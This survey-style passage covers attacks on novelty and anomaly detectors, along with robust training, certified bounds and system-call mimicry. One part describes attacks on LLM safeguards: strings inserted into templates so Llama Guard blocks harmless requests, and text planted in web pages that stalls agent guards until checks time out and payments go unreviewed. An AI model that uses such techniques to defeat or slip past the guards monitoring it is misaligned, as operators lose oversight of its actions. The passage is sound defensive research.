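However, these attacks were probably too weak to test the detector. On CIFAR-100, four of the five left SaGD slightly better at separating familiar from novel images than it was without an attack. PGD, for instance, raised its AUROC from 0.873 to 0.881, which an attack following the gradient of the novelty score should not do. All five are standard attacks on a classifier's label. For OSAD, another hardened detector, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.813 when the attack on familiar images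 targeted the label and 0.544 when it targeted the detector. SaGD's results are therefore good evidence that it tolerates familiar images altered for some other purpose, but little evidence of how it handles images altered to trigger the alarm.

### Text and vehicle networks

Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, tried the reverse attack on three detectors that flag text reworded to fool a classifier and send it to a human moderator. RedHerring adds words to an ordinary text until the detector flags it, while keeping the classifier's label correct. On average, the detectors' accuracy was 39, 62 and 39 percentage points lower on the altered texts than on the originals. The classifiers were as accurate as before or more so.

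Rusert counts these alarms as errors because the change to the text did no harm, though one can object that they were correct, since somebody had altered the text. A moderator who sees an alarm next to a correct label is likely to blame the detector. Rusert also found that a simple check on the classifier's confidence, which requires no retraining, reversed much of the attack's effect.

False alarms can be hard to cause. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, tested five classifiers that label each message on a car's internal network as normal or malicious. The attack could change each of a message's eight data bytes, which range from 0 to 255, by up to 5. It largely failed to make any of the classifiers label normal messages as malicious, but it made all five miss many more malicious messages.

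This may be partly because normal messages outnumbered malicious ones by about 30 to 1 in the training data, which biases a classifier toward labelling uncertain messages as normal. These classifiers were also trained on labelled attacks, whereas a novelty detector is trained only on familiar data and flags anything that differs from it. The evidence is mixed even for vehicle networks, since Hossain and Moriano cite earlier work in which similar attacks reliably caused false alarms.

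### What an attacker gains from an automatic response

If a person reviews each alarm, a single false one takes a little of that person's time. An automatic response can do much more harm. If the system refuses flagged inputs, an attacker can block the service with false alarms. If it instead switches to a simpler mode, the attacker can keep it there, with fewer abilities or weaker protection. An attacker with access to only one person's inputs can shut that person out while the service works normally for everyone else.

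Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, demonstrate the last of these on language models. Their main targets were versions of Llama Guard, a separate model that reads each request and classifies it as safe or unsafe. Like a novelty detector, it can wrongly accept an input or wrongly reject one. The attacker inserts a short string into the template that the victim's software adds to every request, for example by exploiting a software flaw or offering a doctored template for download. The guard then rejects harmless requests on any subject, including mathematics and programming.

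With full access to Llama Guard 3, researchers found strings of about 40 characters that made it block 98.8% of harmless requests when placed at the end. Strings inserted at a random position made it block 83.5%. The figures for the first version of Llama Guard were 96.3% and 53.5%, so the newer version was easier to trigger. Llama Guard 3 still blocked 97.6% of harmless requests when the strings could not contain words from a list of toxic terms.

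Attackers who could only send queries were less successful. They got about 85% of requests blocked on Llama Guard 3, 53% on GPT-3.5 and 16% on GPT-4o. The last two are OpenAI models that refuse unsafe requests themselves. Strings built for Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% of requests when sent unchanged to GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that GPT-4o's better reasoning protects it.

They also tried two existing defences against adversarial text. Both made the attack less successful, but the guards then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of ordinary ones.

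Anyone who can edit a victim's template could also break it, so triggering the guard instead mainly helps the attacker hide the attack. The victim gets what looks like a routine refusal and may try rewording the request, while the operator sees a safeguard that appears to be working.

### Delaying the verdict instead of changing it

An attacker can also make a guard useless without causing it to misclassify anything. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked guards for AI agents, programs that use a language model to browse websites, write code or operate a computer. Before each action, the guard reads what the agent has seen and proposes to do, writes an analysis, and allows or blocks the action. The attacker plants text in a web page or file that the agent will read. The text resembles the guard's own checklist of risks, so the guard writes a very long analysis.

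Across eight guard models, the attack multiplied the length of the analysis by 13 to 63. Six earlier methods for making language models produce long outputs lengthened it by a factor of at most 1.2, because they used unrelated puzzles that the guard ignored. In a system of several cooperating agents, one check took more than 12 minutes, up to 148 times as long as normal. Agents that had never handled the planted text waited about two minutes because they shared the guard.

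Zhang and colleagues' attack raises the guard's error rate, whereas this one uses up its computation. A guard could have no false alarms among the checks it finishes and still bring the agent to a halt, so a benchmark of error rates would not reveal the weakness. This also matters when choosing a detector, because softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance take practically the same computation for every input of a given size. An attacker can't slow them down in this way, though it can still cause them to make errors.

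The two effects can occur together. One of the guards rated the risk of each action by a coding agent. Without the attack, it rated none as high risk, but some of the planted texts led it to give legitimate actions that rating.

A time limit prevents endless analysis, but the designer then has to decide what happens when a check doesn't finish. If the gate blocks the action (fails closed), the delay causes a false alarm, and if it allows the action (fails open), the delay may cause a miss.

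Zhou and colleagues compared a fail-closed gate, which blocks an action if its check doesn't finish, with a fail-open gate, which allows it. They tested a web agent on ten shopping tasks with a limit of 30 seconds per check. The agent completed five tasks without an attack. Under attack, it completed three with the fail-closed gate and six with the fail-open gate. Ten tasks are too few for these differences to mean much, but the individual actions are more informative. The fail-closed gate blocked 34 of 55 actions. With the fail-open gate, the agent completed an 11-step purchase in which 10 checks timed out, and it submitted the payment without a review.

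Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins either way. That is true of an attacker who wants only disruption, but a thief who wants an unauthorised payment gains nothing if it is blocked. The designer can also set a separate rule for each action, for example by letting the agent scroll a page after an unfinished check but not make a payment.

### Is a false alarm the safe error?

Designers often accept extra false alarms to avoid misses, because they reason that stopping causes delay while carrying on may kill people. This policy assumes that stopping is safe, which is reasonable for the shopping agent, whose user can retry a blocked purchase, and for a robot arm that can pause above a table.

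Let p be the probability that an input is dangerous, M the harm from a miss and F the harm from a false alarm. Flagging the input does less expected harm than accepting it when

p·M > (1 − p)·F.

If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the gate should flag anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If the two errors are equally harmful, it should flag only inputs that are more likely dangerous than not. A single threshold can't suit a car, because F can change within seconds. Braking to a halt is a nuisance on an empty side street, but it can cause a collision in the fast lane of a motorway.

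An attacker can also choose when a false alarm occurs. If stopping would be dangerous during 1% of a car's driving time, and natural false alarms are unrelated to traffic, about 1% of them will occur at a dangerous moment. An attacker can time every false alarm they cause for such a moment, and a safety figure averaged over ordinary test drives would not reflect this.

*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) shows that an attacker may be able to make a self-driving car overcautious without access to its software. The paper looks for weaknesses in the planner, the part of the system that decides when to cruise and when to stop, and assumes the attacker can only place ordinary-looking objects nearby, such as cardboard boxes off the road. Such objects can make an overcautious planner fail to complete its trip or perform much worse. The paper mainly covers lost service for robotaxis and deliveries, so it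 is not evidence of crashes. It attributes the weakness to designers' tendency to make planners conservative to avoid accidents, and the same reasoning favours false alarms.

Whether an alarm is safe depends on what the system does next. If the system discards the flagged input, a false alarm can have the same effect as a miss. In Chen and colleagues' example, the system discards a flagged stop sign, so the car may drive through the junction. Similarly, if a car's network dropped every message that its intrusion detector flagged, a false alarm would remove a genuine braking command.

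If a car's detector becomes unavailable, the car should slow down, keep monitoring the road with whatever still works, and pull over where there is room. This is better than a fail-closed gate, which may leave the car stationary in moving traffic, or a fail-open gate, which lets it continue at full speed without the safeguard. The fallback must not depend on the failed detector, and it must be safe to enter at any moment, because an attacker may choose when to trigger it. If it relies on fewer sensors than normal driving, the attacker can use a false alarm to force the car into a mode that is easier to deceive.

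## What robust training and formal guarantees achieve

Most novelty detectors fail under attack because small changes to an image can greatly change its novelty score. In robust training, designers train the detector on inputs altered by an attack, then test it against new attacks. Designers can also prove that no change within a given perturbation budget raises the classifier's confidence above a certain value. Robustly trained detectors perform much better under attack than undefended ones, though the evidence depends on how good the test attacks are. Proofs don't depend on test attacks, but so far they cover only small changes to novel inputs.

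### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns and teaches it the right answer on the altered inputs. Chen and colleagues built a defence of this kind, called ALOE, that alters both familiar images and outliers, meaning unrelated images that stand in for novel ones. It minimises

E[max_δ −log p_y(x + δ)] + λ · E[max_δ L(p(z + δ), uniform)],

where x is a familiar image with label y, z is an outlier, δ is a change within the budget, and L measures how far the class probabilities are from uniform. PGD approximates each inner maximum, and ordinary training then lowers the resulting loss.

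Chen and colleagues compared ALOE with simpler versions on CIFAR-10, attacking both familiar and novel images with a budget of 1/255. Training on altered familiar images alone gave an AUROC of 0.667 under attack. Adding unaltered outliers raised it to 0.784, and ALOE, which alters the outliers as well, reached 0.913. Under the same attack, ALOE missed 54% of novel images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Without an attack, its AUROC was 0.983, about the same as that of undefended outlier exposure.

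ALOE does much worse with a larger perturbation budget. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained and attacked it at 8/255, the AUROC of its softmax confidence fell from 0.843 to 0.287.

*ATOM* (2020), from the same researchers as ALOE, focuses on choosing which outliers to train on. Most random outliers are easy to recognise, so training on them can leave a loose boundary around the familiar data. ATOM instead selects outliers close to the current boundary and alters them. It doesn't alter familiar images, which is why attacks on those images defeat it so easily. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked both familiar images and outliers at 8/255, ATOM's AUROC was 0.067, lower than when they attacked either kind alone.

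Attacking both familiar and novel images is a harder test than attacking only one kind, because it effectively doubles the attack's budget. Suppose a familiar image has a novelty score of 2, a novel one has a score of 5, and an attack can move any score by 2. Altering either image alone leaves the novel one with the higher score, but altering both can move the familiar image to 4 and the novel one to 3, which reverses their order.

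### Generating better outliers

Any fixed collection of outliers covers only some of the ways an input can be novel, so ATD, the detector by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, adds artificial outliers from a generative adversarial network. In this network, a generator produces imitations of familiar data, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. The discriminator then serves as the novelty detector.

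ATD's generator produces feature vectors instead of whole images, which is an easier task. A network already trained to resist attacks extracts the features of real images. During training, attacks alter familiar images and a set of real outliers, but not the generator's output, because altering that made the detector less robust. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, ATD's AUROC averaged 0.943 over eight collections of novel images without an attack. It was 0.862 when the attack altered only novel images and 0.693 when it altered both novel and familiar ones. Replacing the robust feature extractor with an ordinary one reduced the last figure to 0.029, so most of the protection depends on the robust extractor.

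Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, argue that training outliers should be varied and close to the familiar data without belonging to it. A one-dimensional version of their theorem shows why closeness matters. In this example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and the novel inputs met in use follow one around 4, both with standard deviation 1. An attacker can move any input by 0.5. If the training outliers are also centred on 4, the best boundary is at 2, and the miss and false-alarm rates under attack are both 6.7%. If the training outliers are centred on 6, the boundary moves to 3, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.6% but raises the miss rate to 31%.

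RODEO produces nearby outliers in four steps:

1. Find words related to the familiar class, such as "nail" for "screw", and add descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw".
2. Add noise to a familiar image and let a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, restore it while CLIP steers the result towards one of the new descriptions.
3. Discard results that still match the familiar class too well.
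4. Train a classifier with an extra class for these outliers, altering all the training images adversarially.

Mirzaei and colleagues attacked both familiar and novel images. In their one-class test on CIFAR-10, one class is familiar and the other nine are novel, and the result is an average over the ten choices of familiar class. With an attack budget of 8/255, RODEO's AUROC fell from 0.874 without an attack to 0.702 under PGD and 0.693 under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks.

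RODEO's generated outliers made little difference on CIFAR-10, where training on ordinary ImageNet photographs as outliers gave an AUROC of 0.693 under PGD. They helped much more on head CT scans, which look nothing like photographs. With an attack budget of 2/255, training on ImageNet outliers gave an AUROC of 0.013 on the scans, while RODEO's outliers gave 0.686. RODEO performed poorly on photographs of defective industrial products, where its AUROC was 0.615 without an attack and 0.149 under PGD.

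### Stabilised features

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, try to undo the attacker's change inside the network. Their detector, AROS, passes an image's features z through a layer that changes them continuously according to dz/dt = h(z). Features that start at an equilibrium, a point where h(z) = 0, stay there. AROS aims for stable equilibria, meaning that features that start nearby move back towards them. For example, if dz/dt = −2(z − z*), any deviation from the equilibrium z* shrinks to 14% of its size in one unit of time.

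In several dimensions, small deviations die out if every eigenvalue of h's matrix of derivatives has a negative real part. A sufficient condition is that each diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. AROS adds penalties to the training loss that push the network towards this condition. It is designed to give familiar and novel inputs separate equilibria, and a final layer helps keep them apart. It needs no outlier images because it fits a Gaussian to the features of each familiar class and draws artificial outliers from the low-probability regions of these Gaussians.

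Stability theory covers only sufficiently small deviations, so it doesn't establish that AROS withstands attacks of any particular size. A change of 8/255 per pixel, for example, may no longer be small enough after passing through the feature extractor. The training penalties also encourage the stability condition on the training data but don't ensure that it holds elsewhere.

AROS nevertheless performed well in experiments. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, CIFAR-100 as the novel data and an attack of 8/255 on both, it reached an AUROC of 0.801. Training with the ordinary classification loss instead of the stability loss gave 0.176. With the stability loss but an ordinary feature extractor, AROS still reached 0.567, which is surprisingly high because attacks usually move an ordinary network's features a long way. The stable layer may correct these deviations, or it may obstruct the gradients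 that gradient attacks rely on. AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, lowered the full detector's AUROC only to 0.789. This is evidence against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### Smoothing over noisy copies

These methods all require training a new network. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, May 2026) describes ROSS, which works with an already trained classifier. ROSS makes 25 copies of each image, adds different random noise to each and computes an existing detection score for each copy. The median m of these scores is harder to manipulate than a single score. ROSS also measures their spread d, the median distance from m, because scores tend to vary more on novel images.

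In this method a high score means familiar. Let q be the value that 95% of familiar images exceed. The final score is

min(q, m) + max(0, m − q)·(1 + λ/d),

where λ sets the weight given to stability. Images with a median below q get no bonus for a small spread, because some very strange images have scores that are stable but low.

The amount of noise determines how much ordinary accuracy the designer gives up. Stoica and colleagues varied it for a detector based on the entropy of the class probabilities, again with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. With a noise level of 0.025 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the AUROC was 0.912 without an attack and 0.189 when the attack altered novel images by up to 8/255. At a level of 0.1, it was 0.847 without the attack and 0.543 with it. At 0.25, the figures were 0.588 and 0.505, so the attack had little effect because the detector was already close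 to chance (0.5) without it.

The main experiments probably overstate ROSS's robustness, because the attacks used the gradient of the original score, not of ROSS's. Stoica and colleagues also tried attacking ROSS itself by averaging gradients over noisy copies. This attack was weaker than the standard one, but they tested it with only five copies and a budget of 4/255. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the dropout detector also failed, but a better one succeeded.

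### Results at the same budget

The table compares these defences using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and an attack budget of 8/255. Mirzaei and Mathis tested the first five on CIFAR-100 images, using 1,000 steps of PGD and then Adaptive AutoAttack, which adjusts its strategy to the defence. The ROSS results are averages over six novel collections under 40 steps of PGD, and they use a base score that estimates an image's distance from the boundaries between classes.

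| Detector | Images attacked | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | Both | 0.942 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| ALOE | Both | 0.788 | 0.161 | 0.115 |
| ATD | Both | 0.820 | 0.371 | 0.348 |
| RODEO | Both | 0.756 | 0.378 | 0.323 |
| AROS | Both | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.764 |
| ROSS | Familiar only | 0.866 | 0.591 | – |
| ROSS | Novel only | 0.866 | 0.588 | – |

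AROS has by far the best results under attack. ATD and RODEO do much worse here than in their original tests, partly because those tests averaged over easier novel collections, such as handwritten digits. AROS's results also depend on the collection. On LSUN photographs of rooms and other scenes, RODEO scored 0.851 under PGD and AROS scored 0.824. With ImageNet as the familiar data and a budget of 4/255, AROS scored between 0.681 and 0.753 on five collections, while RODEO stayed below 0.2.

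A gate has to run at one threshold, where the results are less impressive. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, AROS missed 39% of the CIFAR-100 images without an attack and 45% with one. Under attack, ATD missed 86% and RODEO missed 81%. When Mirzaei and Mathis swapped the two data sets, so that CIFAR-100 was familiar, AROS missed 68% under attack. An attacker who can try several images would soon get one past any of these detectors.

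### Bounding confidence in a whole neighbourhood

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduces GOOD, a method that replaces the search for a successful attack with a calculation that covers every attack within the allowed perturbation size. GOOD uses interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output.

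Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, and both inputs can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Its largest output is 2·0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, and its smallest is 2·0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. The maximum is calculated from the upper end of the range for inputs with positive weights and the lower end for inputs with negative weights. ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, leaves both limits unchanged.

The resulting ranges are valid but can be too wide. For example, if two units copy the same pixel, their difference is always zero. Interval arithmetic treats them as independent, so for a pixel between 0.4 and 0.6 it gives a difference from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate in deep networks, which limits GOOD to fairly shallow ones.

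At the output, the method bounds the gap between each pair of logits. In a ten-class network, if no logit can exceed another by more than u, confidence can't exceed 1/(1 + 9e⁻ᵘ). This limit is 23% for u = 1 but 94% for u = 5, so a loose bound is of little use. Training on outliers lowers the bound. In one example, GOOD guarantees that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel can raise a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on a picture of a chimpanzee above 22.7%.

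The guaranteed AUROC compares the confidence on unaltered familiar images with the highest confidence that the bound permits around each novel image. It is therefore a lower limit on the AUROC under any attack within the budget on the novel images, but it does not cover attacks on familiar images.

GOOD's guarantees are stronger when familiar and novel images are easier to tell apart. For a network trained on house numbers, with a budget of 0.03, the guaranteed AUROC was at least 0.973 on each of four novel collections, including photographs and noise. The network classified 96.3% of house numbers correctly, slightly more than with normal training, so strong guarantees needn't make a classifier less accurate.

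For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.01 and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, obtaining a guarantee made detection of unaltered novel images worse. Outlier exposure detected these images with an AUROC of 0.924 but provided no guarantee. Applying GOOD's bound to every training outlier gave a guaranteed AUROC of 0.542, barely better than chance, and cut the AUROC on unaltered images to 0.700. This is probably because the training outliers included some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, so training could not lower confidence on them without also lowering it on familiar images. Applying the bound to only the easiest 80% of outliers kept the AUROC on unaltered images at 0.856 but lowered the guaranteed AUROC to 0.423.

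Bitterwolf and colleagues also checked CCU, the earlier method that certifies balls around noise images. For changes limited per pixel, its guarantees were vacuous.

### A certified discriminator beside the classifier

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid most of the cost by separating the proof from the classifier. Their method, ProoD, trains a small network to estimate the probability g(x) that an image is familiar, and uses interval bounds to keep g low around every training outlier. A separate classifier of any size gives the class probabilities p_k(x). The combined output is

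g(x)·p_k(x) + (1 − g(x))/K.

Because p_k(x) is at most 1, confidence cannot exceed g(x) + (1 − g(x))/K, whatever the attacker does to the classifier. If g stays below 0.2 throughout a neighbourhood, a ten-class system's confidence stays below 28% there. Outlier exposure during training already makes the classifier uncertain on unaltered novel images, so the small network matters mainly when an attack has made the classifier overconfident.

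ProoD also fixes the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the data. The logit of g is a constant plus a weighted sum of ReLU outputs, and training keeps all the weights negative. If at least one of those outputs keeps growing along a ray, the logit falls without limit, so g tends to zero and every class probability tends to 1/K. The proof depends on this condition, which held in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

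The table gives their results for a budget of 0.01 when only the novel images are attacked. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs of nine types of animal.

| Familiar data | Novel data | AUROC, outlier exposure | AUROC, ProoD | Guaranteed AUROC, ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.923 | 0.915 | 0.197 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.575 |
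| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.674 |

Accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of outlier exposure's on all three familiar data sets, so ordinary performance is almost unaffected. The guarantees are modest, however, because the detector itself is weak under attack. The best attacks lowered AUROC to within 1.4 percentage points of the guaranteed value on every collection, so better proofs wouldn't improve the guarantees much.

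Even a guaranteed AUROC of 0.674 may give a gate no protection. Suppose an attack can raise the confidence on every novel image to a level that 67% of familiar images exceed. The AUROC is then 0.67, but a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts every altered novel image. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no method at the time, including theirs, could prove a useful limit on the miss rate at such a threshold.

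Their work also shows why proofs are useful. Training a network to be uncertain about novel images can make its confidence constant around them. The gradient is then zero, so a gradient-based attack that starts there cannot find a confident region even if one lies within the budget. Meinke and colleagues therefore used several starting points, including a reduced-contrast version of each image, and added an attack that does not use gradients. Under these attacks, versions of ATOM and ACET that they retrained on CIFAR-10 had AUROCs of 0.217 and 0.040 against CIFAR-100 images, far below what earlier tests had suggested.

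### Why a large advance in detection would be surprising

Some detectors aim to catch familiar images that an attacker has altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector that works against changes of size ε can be used to build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2 about as well. Noticing that an image has been altered is therefore closer in difficulty to labeling it correctly than it seems.

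Take a classifier with a detector attached, so that it either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, gives either the correct label or a rejection. The new classifier handles an input x′ as follows:

1. Search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the original system doesn't reject.
2. Return the label that the system gives to that image.

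If an attacker made x′ by changing x by at most ε/2, the search must succeed, because x itself is in range and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x′ and therefore within ε of x. The system either labels such an image correctly or rejects it, and the search returns only images the system accepts, so the label is correct.

The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, but it is too slow to use. For a 32 by 32 colour image and ε = 8/255, the search may change each of the 3,072 values by up to four levels either way, which allows up to 9^3072 images, or about 10^2931. The construction can still be used to check published claims. A claim that a detector stops 90% of attacks at 8/255 with few false alarms implies that a similarly successful classifier exists at 4/255. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them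 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

Because so many defences have failed, a weak attack is usually the more likely explanation for such a claim, but the claim could be true. A very robust classifier might exist that is too slow to run, and detection might be the practical way to benefit from it.

The argument also doesn't cover a detector that only has to recognise altered novel images. ProoD keeps confidence low around flowers and aircraft without making the classifier any better at labelling altered animals. This may be why guarantees for novel images reduce accuracy so little. GOOD's CIFAR-10 classifier was 90.1% accurate with a budget of 0.01 for novel images. Bitterwolf and colleagues contrast this with the 71.2% accuracy of a classifier that used the same kind of bound to protect against changes to familiar images, with a slightly smaller budget of 2/255.

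### Learning novelty from familiar data alone

Novelty detection has limits even when nobody alters the inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems for learning novelty detection in the probably approximately correct (PAC) framework. Roughly, a problem is learnable in this framework if enough training data make the learner's error almost as low as that of the best available detector, for every distribution under consideration.

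Training data made up of familiar inputs don't reveal what the novel inputs will be. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all inputs in use are novel. If the novel inputs all lie between 0 and 0.1, the best detector flags everything in that range, including the 10% of familiar inputs that fall there. If they all lie above 2, the best detector accepts everything from 0 to 1 and makes no errors. The training data are identical in both cases, so no amount of them can determine whether the detector should flag inputs between 0 and 0.1.

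This example assumes that novel and familiar inputs can overlap. Without overlap, the same problem can arise if the detectors are too simple. Suppose half the familiar inputs lie near 0 and half near 10, and each available detector accepts a single interval. If the novel inputs lie near 5, the best detector rejects one familiar group, but if they lie near 20, the best detector accepts everything from 0 to 10. Again, the training data don't determine which case holds. A detector that could accept two separate intervals would make no errors in either case.

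The impossibility results therefore depend on which novel distributions are possible and which detectors are available. Fang notes that some of the results' conditions may not hold in practice and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning in several practical settings. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax uniform learnability, which requires one amount of training data to be enough for every case, to non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker definition, and the paper provides algorithms for the learnable cases.

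The weaker definition is reasonable for naturally occurring novel inputs, which don't change in response to the detector. It is less reassuring when an attacker chooses the novel inputs after training, because the designer can't know in advance how much data would be enough.

### Attackers outside the budget

A budget of 0.01 allows each pixel to change by about two and a half brightness levels out of 255. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by a hundred levels or more, so the certificate doesn't cover even such a small shift. It also doesn't cover attacks that rotate an object, repaint it or generate a new image from scratch. Meinke and colleagues note that ProoD's architecture could work with other kinds of change, but only with a different method of proof. The designer would also have to list those changes in advance.

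Each certificate also applies only to the neighbourhood of a particular novel image. The gate receives an altered image without the original, so it can't look up the original's certificate. The designer can only measure how strong the guarantees are on a test collection and hope that attackers start from similar images.

The guaranteed AUROC is an average over all starting images, but attackers can choose which image to start from. Suppose a detector provably ranks 99% of novel images below every familiar one, whatever an attacker does within the budget, but guarantees nothing for the remaining 1%. Its guaranteed AUROC is 0.99, yet if the detector accepts one image in that 1% as familiar, an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Meinke and colleagues considered a measure based on the worst novel image in the collection, but rejected it as uninformative because a single image with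 high confidence would bring it close to zero.

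## Mimicry of normal behaviour in intrusion detection

Unlike an attacker who alters images under a perturbation budget, an intruder on a computer does not have to stay close to an original. The intruder wants a particular result, such as a secret account with full privileges, and can use any sequence of actions that produces it, including one that looks normal to the detector. Security researchers began to study such mimicry in the early 2000s and found an exact condition for when it is possible.

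### Detectors that learn a program's habits

A program must go through the operating system to open a file, send data over a network or start another program, and each request it makes is a system call. In 1996, Forrest and colleagues proposed detecting intrusions from the order of these calls. Their detector records the calls a program makes in normal use, slides a short window (typically six calls) along the record and stores every sequence it finds. Later it counts how many windows of new activity are not in the store. A mail program that suddenly changes a file, waits for network connections and starts another program would probably produce several unfamiliar windows in a row.

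Suppose a program can perform five actions, P, Q, R, S and T, and the detector stores pairs of actions instead of windows of six. The training sequence is P Q R P S Q P Q R, which contains the pairs PQ, QR, RP, PS, SQ and QP. An attacker takes over the program just after it has performed R P, and wants to perform S and later R. Performing R directly after S raises an alarm, because the pair SR is new. Inserting Q between them avoids the alarm, because PS, SQ and QR are all stored. If Q does not interfere with the attacker's plan, the attack succeeds undetected.

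A detector that stores triples would catch S Q R, but it would accept S Q P Q R. The longer window makes the attack longer without preventing it. The detector would still catch any attack that needs T, however much filler the attacker adds, because T never occurred in training and so no accepted sequence contains it.

### When the two sets overlap

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, turned this reasoning into a general test. Let A be the set of all sequences that the detector accepts, and M the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. Mimicry is possible exactly when

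A ∩ M ≠ ∅,

that is, when at least one sequence belongs to both sets. In the example, M contains every sequence in which S comes before R with only harmless actions in between, and S Q R is in both A and M.

A computer can check this condition by treating each set as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states. The detector's state is the last five system calls. The next call leads to a new state if the resulting six-call window is in the store, and to a permanent alarm state if it isn't. The goal's state is the number of required calls the attacker has made so far. A search through the combined states either finds a sequence that reaches the goal without an alarm or proves that none exists. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, the search took less than a second.

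M is usually large because filler is easy to find. Almost any system call does nothing if the attacker gives it an invalid argument, such as the name of a file that doesn't exist. The call fails, but every detector Wagner and Soto knew of ignored whether calls succeeded. Nearly all also ignored the arguments, so opening a shared library to read it looked the same as opening the password file to change it.

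### The test on pH

Wagner and Soto tried their method on pH, the only working detector of this kind whose source code they could obtain. pH raises alarms and slows a program down as unfamiliar windows accumulate. They trained it for two days on a file server that was handling hundreds of large downloads. They then took a published attack on that server; pH detected the attack in its original form.

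The attack gave the intruder an interactive command line with full privileges. It made 15 system calls, which Wagner and Soto reduced to seven by merging nine repeated calls into one. Their search found no undetected version, however much filler it added. Nothing in the server's stored behaviour led to three of the seven calls, as with T in the example.

But an intruder doesn't need any of the three. One created a directory where an existing one would have served, and the other two were needed only for the command line. Wagner and Soto reasoned that an intruder might be equally satisfied with adding a privileged account to the password file. For that goal, the search found a sequence with zero mismatches, so no alarm threshold would catch it. The sequence contains more than 130 calls, of which eight carry out the attack and the rest are filler.

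They checked the sequence offline with a stricter detector trained on the same data, and never ran it as a live attack. They also tested only one attack on one program and assumed that the intruder can take control of the program without making a suspicious call. They conclude that the risk exists but its size is unknown.

A defender who had stopped after the first search would have had a correct proof that this attack could not evade pH, but the proof would not have covered an intruder with a slightly different goal. In general, a proof that A and M don't overlap covers only the attacker goals that the defender has listed.

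The change from 15 calls to more than 130 also shows that a mimicry attack need not closely resemble the original, so guarantees that cover only small changes are of little use here. But the intruder has less freedom in one respect than the image attacker, who can change every pixel a little. If a program's normal behaviour is narrow enough, the detector makes some of the intruder's goals unreachable.

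### Narrowing what counts as normal

The natural defence is to make A smaller by recording more about each call. *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection* (Gao, Reiter and Song, 2004) compares detectors that also record where in the program's code a call comes from and which functions are active. Adding this information, or keeping a longer history of calls, can remove sequences from A but cannot add any.

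Gao and colleagues showed how an intruder could forge this information, a possibility that earlier designers had largely disregarded. However, the intruder's code has to carry the forged addresses, which makes it considerably larger. Many software flaws leave room for only a little foreign code, so some become impossible to exploit.

Recording the arguments of system calls also helps, because filler calls tend to have very unusual ones. *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2006) reports that a detector Kruegel and colleagues built on this principle catches Wagner and Soto's sequence. Its designers did not claim that it stops all mimicry.

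Inoue and Somayaji, the latter of whom had helped build pH, thought the field was accepting too much extra training and too many false alarms in exchange for such resistance. A detector that makes finer distinctions needs more training before it has seen all of a program's legitimate behaviour, and any legitimate behaviour it hasn't yet seen causes a false alarm. Gao and colleagues had left this problem out by assuming adequate training.

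Some designers avoided those false alarms by deriving A from the program's code instead of from observation, so that the detector accepts every path the program could legitimately take. But such a detector misses attacks that use legitimate paths, such as those that trigger malicious code hidden in the program from the start or exploit a flaw in how the program checks passwords. Inoue and Somayaji point out that most of the attacks in Forrest's original experiments injected no code. One of them gave a mail program an unusual option, which caused it to write a message to a place the attacker had prepared.

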